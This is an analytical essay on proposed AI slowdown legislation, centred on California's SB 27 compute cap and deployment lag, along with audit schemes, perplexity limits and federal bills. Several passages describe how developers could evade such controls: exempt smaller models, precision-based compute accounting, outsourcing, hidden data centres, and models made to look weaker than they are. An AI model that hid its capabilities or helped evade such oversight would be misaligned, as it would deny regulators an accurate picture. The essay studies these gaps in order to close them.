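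The criticism worked because people could read the bill, which Politico had to obtain from a leak. Companies give legislators many drafts that the public never sees. A legislature could require them to publish any text they propose for a law, much as they already must disclose their lobbying spending. That would not give officials the expertise they lack, and *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* also recommends building expertise inside government and finding non-industry funding for AI research. Publishing drafts would cost much less than those measures and could start at once.

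## What proposed slowdown laws would achieve

Anthropic's leaked draft would have let a court block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. SB 27, which California senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would continuously slow research at the largest AI companies, even if no one had shown that a particular model was dangerous. The bill is a detailed attempt to write pacing into law, but some of its strongest supporters have published a long list of its faults.

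Proposed slowdown laws had little earlier work to draw on. The think tank IFP calls the term "pacing" vague, but thinks American policymakers should start preparing, partly because a public backlash against AI could otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Leicht sorts the possible rules into three types. One type, the input limit, reduces the resources that go into AI development, in practice usually compute. A law might cap the share of a company's chips used for research, leaving the rest for customers or safety work. Leicht says such limits are popular because they are easy to measure and easy to agree to. Mark Zuckerberg has even suggested that Meta might move some of its compute from research to customers. To enforce the limit, an inspector has to know how many chips the company has and what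 they are used for. The company can evade the limit by labelling research as something else, moving it to chips the inspector doesn't know about, or paying another firm to do it.

A safety gate stops development until the company meets a safety standard. Somebody has to measure how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work, which is much harder than counting chips. In the AI Futures Project's version, outside assessors would enforce a limit on the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that kills or permanently disempowers humanity), for example less than 1% per month. The project considers this the ideal rule if officials can carry it out well, because it would reward a company for choosing a safer design even if that design were ten times less efficient. But the risk figure would be a matter of judgement, so a company could look for lenient assessors. Even a company that stayed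 just under 1% a month would run a risk of about 11% over a year and 45% over five years.

Speed limits restrict how much AI can progress in a given period, whatever the source of the progress. This is their great advantage over a cap on compute, since better methods can produce progress even when compute is capped. Leicht thinks an enforced speed limit would in effect ban runaway recursive self-improvement. But the regulator needs a reliable measure of capability, and a company can make a model look weaker than it is or improve it in ways the measure doesn't capture.

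The types also depend on one another. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company that fails a safety test has to stop training, and somebody must then check that none of its data centres is training a forbidden model. So even a pure safety gate needs a way of restricting compute.

Leicht also argues that people who dislike regulation may have a reason to want slower AI progress. If progress frightens politicians badly enough, they may take control of the whole industry, and a slower pace might prevent that.

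### What SB 27 would do

SB 27 contains two main restrictions, both starting on 1 April 2027. The first would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to frontier research, including training, experiments and the AI agents that help with them. The second, a deployment lag, would bar a company from using a model to automate frontier research for a set period after the model's weights last changed. During that period, the company could still train the model, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The bill doesn't yet give a figure for either the cap or the lag.

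These details come from *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, which wants the bill to pass and has advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project. This makes the paper's criticisms more convincing, but it is also a reason for some caution about the paper's estimate of the benefits.

The restrictions would apply to "very large frontier developers". A company would be one if it had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research over the previous 12 months, counting both compute and pay. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill is aimed at five labs and that the state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. From July 2027 the office could also limit the rate of progress in other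 ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety. SB 27 therefore combines an input limit with the power to impose a speed limit. Its companion, AB 1, is closer to a safety gate. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it, AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 by adding embedded evaluators and real enforcement. (A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.)

Covered companies would have to publish regular reports on what their models can do, how much AI speeds up their employees' work and how they divide their compute. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes these reports as monthly and subject to independent verification. But verification would start only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the companies itself, so California would have to rely on each company's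 own account of how much research it was doing.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop a breach and to fine the company for every day it lasted. The maximum daily fine would be $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher. That percentage is blank too. A fine of $1 million a day would hardly affect Anthropic, but a fine of 0.1% would be about $68 million a day at the company's third-quarter revenue rate, or $2 billion for a month. Lifland and colleagues worry that the penalties might still be too weak, since nobody could face criminal charges.

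The April start date is ambitious. According to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, less than three months earlier. A new California law normally takes effect the following January, and an earlier start requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Yet April may be too late for the danger the AI Futures Project has in mind. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will be better than the best human AI researchers by May 2027. His colleagues give the same odds for dates later in 2027.

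Mowshowitz endorses the bill. He says he wouldn't have a year ago, because he would have been too worried that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks there is no time left to avoid that risk. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon supports parts of the bill but doubts that a cap on the share of compute is the right measure. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says an unbelievable amount of work remains.

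### The exemption for smaller models

Lifland and colleagues object most to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The cap and the lag cover only models trained with more compute than that, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. This gets easier every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model trained just under the threshold will match one that used 6 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods after one year, and one that used 3.6 × 10^26 after two.

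The best current models may not be far above the threshold. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that many had used considerably less. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this really bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute. A reply points out that "most" may leave out the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable. Even so, some very capable models may have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in California's existing law.

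How much the exemption matters depends on the length of the lag. Under SB 27 a company could choose between an older, larger model whose waiting period had ended and a brand-new model just below the threshold. The new model is the better choice once improvements in efficiency have made up for its smaller size, which takes

log(*C* / 10^25) / log 6 years

where *C* is the compute that went into the larger model.

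| Compute of the larger model | Age at which a new exempt model matches it |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 months |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 7 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 15 months |

Setting a lag longer than the figure in the right-hand column has no extra effect. If the legislature chose the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants, the exemption would not shorten the lag in any of these cases. If it chose the nine months that the AI Futures Project suggested in August, and frontier models used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the exemption would cut the lag to seven months.

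Lifland and colleagues are more pessimistic, and think a new exempt model can probably already beat the older models that a lag of several months would allow. With a six-month lag and frontier models of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, efficiency would have to be rising ninefold a year for them to be right. That is quite possible, since the sixfold estimate was made before OpenAI's pretraining loss recently began falling faster. But if frontier models used 10^26 FLOP, efficiency would have to be rising a hundredfold a year. And if some methods work well only in very large training runs, small models will gain less from them.

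The legislature could fix this simply by applying the cap and the lag to every model that covered companies use for frontier research. This wouldn't affect small developers, because the bill covers only companies that spend more than $1 billion.

### Other ways round the cap

The $1 billion test has a similar gap, because it counts only research on models above the threshold. A company that spends $3 billion a year on AI research could move enough work to smaller models that only $900 million goes to larger ones. It would then no longer be a very large frontier developer, and the cap wouldn't apply to it.

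Measuring compute is also harder than it sounds. The bill counts operations but lets each company decide how, and many chips can do about twice as many operations per second if they use less precise numbers. Suppose a company uses 30% of its chips for research and 70% for customers, and all the chips are the same. If it counts the customers' chips at the faster rate, they contribute 140 units of compute instead of 70, and the share for research falls to

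30 / (30 + 140) ≈ 18%

although no chip has changed jobs. Companies with a wide mix of chips would have more room for this sort of accounting, which would also make the cap unfair.

Outsourcing may be harder to prevent. A start-up could rent a large developer's newest model and use it for AI research with no waiting period. The compute would count as serving a customer, which would help the developer meet its cap. If the developer then bought the start-up or its findings, it would get much the same research indirectly. A ban on buying such findings would help, but the start-up could still publish them, or its staff could change jobs.

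### Whether a cap would buy a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay, which is the most specific figure anyone has offered. Lifland and colleagues say that SB 27 might gain "a year or so", but only if things go quite well.

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how sensitive such estimates are. Suppose that without a cap the explosion would begin in 11 months, and that a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. A 15% cap leaves it with 23% of its previous research compute. Research slows less than compute falls, because people would drop the least promising experiments first. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, it falls to 48% of its previous level. The remaining 11 months of work then take almost 23 months, a delay of about a year.

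| Assumptions | Delay |
|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 12 months |
| Research speed is proportional to compute | 36 months |
| Research speed depends on the fourth root of compute | 5 months |
| The cap starts three months later | 8.5 months |

Nobody knows how closely the speed of AI research depends on compute, so the second and third rows fairly represent the uncertainty. The last row is more useful to a legislature because it shows that, in this example, each month that passes before the cap starts shortens the delay it causes by slightly more than a month.

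A cap on the *share* of compute also becomes looser as companies buy more chips. If a company quadrupled its computing power, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, and it could do nearly as much research as before the cap. It would still be slower than a company with no cap, but the delay would be shorter than in the table. The office could correct for this because it can adjust the cap every quarter, but officials would have to be willing to keep tightening it.

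In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Dean argue that a cap on AI R&D compute slows research at once, while a deployment lag has bigger benefits in the long term. At Anthropic's estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, a three-month-old model can handle tasks 59% as long as the newest model can. If AI research sped up until the length doubled every month, a three-month-old model could handle tasks only an eighth as long. Lifland and Dean would ideally combine the two policies, but they consider them close enough in value that campaigners should push for whichever is more likely to pass.

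Some companies have begun slowing down voluntarily. According to Parekh, Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its researchers can keep looking for better methods during the delay, so the model may end up less than six weeks behind where it would have been.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would instead forbid companies to use a model for their own AI research until it is public. That would close the gap between insiders and everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that the incentives would be too perverse, because releasing a model would also speed up a company's research, giving it a strong reason to rush the release.

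Lifland and colleagues would use an extra year for safety research, limiting the concentration of power, and negotiating federal and international rules. The delay would be worth much less if governments did none of this.

### Verified compute disclosures

Enforcing a cap on research depends on good evidence of how a company uses its chips. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to start publishing verified compute disclosures, the audited breakdowns that Larsen and Dean propose, before any law requires them. The log behind each disclosure would record who started each job, which chips it used and for how long. Published conversion rates would give an hour on a fast chip more weight than an hour on a slow one. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs, and the company might publish the totals every two weeks.

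In one illustration, a pacing rule cuts the share of compute used for capabilities research from 64% to 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for research that doesn't improve capabilities rises from 4% to 11%.

Each report would also describe a sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as harmless, with larger projects more likely to be included. Checking this sample would be an easy way to catch false labels. If 5% of the compute classed as harmless were used for capabilities research, there would be a 79% chance that the sample included at least one such project. Over two reports, the chance would be 95%. But the check works only if a reader finds the mislabelled project's description suspicious, and it can't detect a data centre that the company never declared.

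According to Lifland, auditors must check both that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that there are no others. He thinks nearly every proposal short of switching the chips off depends on both checks. Even a deployment lag requires counting compute, because a company could break it by running the forbidden model on hidden chips.

Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong motive to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the law allowed. In the invented example, this would cut the delay from 12 months to about eight. An audited cap could still slow research considerably, but regulators should set it below the level they want.

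Separating capabilities research from safety research remains the weakest part of the proposed laws. In August the AI Futures Project suggested avoiding this problem by requiring companies to spend perhaps 25% of their compute on "transparent" safety work and, with limited exceptions, publish all the code and results. Auditors wouldn't need to judge whether each project was really about safety, because a company that used this compute to develop a valuable new method would be giving it to its competitors. But the method would also reach foreign developers and anyone else who might misuse it, so some methods would have to stay secret, and for each exception someone would again have to decide whether the work was safety research.

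Anthropic has published its first figures on how it divides its compute, and says that independent evaluators from several organisations will check them. A voluntary trial like this is useful even to people who distrust the company, because it gives auditors practice and shows which jobs are hardest to classify. If the trial went well, California would have less reason to wait until October 2028.

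### OpenAI's proposed limits

Pachocki suggests that AI companies agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to train models beyond it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a concrete milestone. One milestone might be a replacement for today's practice of monitoring the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Once they passed the milestone, the companies would agree on the next limit.

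He expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test, though he doesn't know what they will be. A score of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about two. At the rate of improvement since early 2026, models would cross this range in about seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the earlier rate.

A perplexity limit has a big advantage over SB 27's threshold, which better methods make obsolete. The limit applies to any model that predicts text well enough, however much the model cost to train.

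But companies don't yet have a common scale. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on held-out data from its own code, which outsiders can't use to test other models. Companies also divide text into different pieces, or tokens, and usually report the average loss per token. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, as Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 105. If one divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their averages are 0.70 and 0.53, and only the second appears to have passed OpenAI's range. Larsen and colleagues think this is easy to solve, because a third party could test everyone's models on the same text. The third party would also have to divide the total loss by something that doesn't vary between companies, such as the number of characters.

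Even with a common test, loss would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, and companies could make their models' loss look worse than it should. Kaplan adds that if a rule limited only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning instead, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

Reinforcement learning poses the most serious problems, because they would arise even if every company were honest. By Lorica's figures, a limit on loss would have allowed the whole jump in capability from GPT-4o to o3. Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build still smarter systems despite the limit.

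Cheating would be easier to deal with if it were always deliberate. Auditors could read the training code and train a suspect model a little further to bring out hidden skills. But a company might have a good technical reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could worsen its perplexity. Auditors would then have to decide whether the choice was ordinary engineering or an evasion.

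Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be worth having, though less valuable than other pacing proposals. Kaplan calls loss a far better guide to capability than total training compute. If that is right, SB 27 relies on the worse measure, because it uses total training compute to decide which models it covers. A regulator could combine perplexity with an index of many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's, which, unlike perplexity, reflects the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan says companies can game the index too, but only at greater cost.

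### Bills in Congress

Federal legislators have taken a different approach from California's. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposed laws differ in how much a company would have to do before anything went wrong. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let officials block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies would have little guidance on how to avoid a block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. This could delay customers' access by months without slowing research, unless companies also needed approval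 to use the model themselves.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that Transformer describes as allowing limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models caused unintended harm to others. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in April 2027, they would begin in October 2028, the same month as SB 27's independent verification and well over a year after Kokotajlo's date for superhuman AI researchers. The delay would allow enough time to hire evaluators and write a decent measure of capability, which is what critics of rushed rules ask for, but it would also leave the companies unrestricted during the period that most worries the bill's supporters.

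The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It would do this without waiting for anyone to judge individual models, and as a federal ban it would apply in every state, whatever state law allowed. Its effect would depend on the list of traits. Too broad a list would ban models already in use, as the article's title suggests, while too narrow a list would let companies build something just as dangerous that lacked one of the traits. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. That would avoid the need to define superintelligence, but officials would still have to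 decide how much help from AI turns ordinary research into self-improvement.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, is the proposal most likely to affect SB 27, and it might not slow AI at all. Newsweek reports that it would create a federal framework and override state laws on AI model development for three years after it passed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, California couldn't enforce SB 27's cap until mid-2030. Whether this would be a loss depends on what the federal framework required in the meantime.

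None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act and the Great American AI Act were still discussion drafts in early December. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### Which flaws more time would fix

SB 27 has missing numbers, a vague definition of the lag and loose rules for counting operations, all typical of a quickly written bill. Legislators can fix these flaws, as well as the exemption for models under 10^25 FLOP, before the bill passes.

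Haste also partly explains why verification would start late, since the cap would begin before California had anyone trained to check it. Postponing the cap until October 2028 would solve that problem but defeat the bill's purpose. It would be better to let the state inspect companies' records from the first day and make full independent audits compulsory later. A few inspectors with access to the logs wouldn't catch every false label, but they would make lying much riskier for a company.

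Even careful drafting would not fix other weaknesses. Researchers cannot sharply separate safety work from capabilities work, companies could learn from outside research, and nobody knows how much a cut in compute slows the discovery of new methods. Another year of study might reduce these uncertainties, though people would probably learn more from watching how companies responded to a modest cap. The size of the fines is a political choice, and the record of SB 53 suggests that a longer debate would make them smaller.

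SB 27 would at least be easier to correct than most laws, since the emergency office could change the cap every quarter without a new act. A cap that was too strict might last only three months, if the office noticed the mistake and admitted it. Mistakes in the bill's definitions would last longer, because in most laws only the legislature can change those. The drafters should therefore spend most of their time before April on the definitions and much less on the exact percentage.
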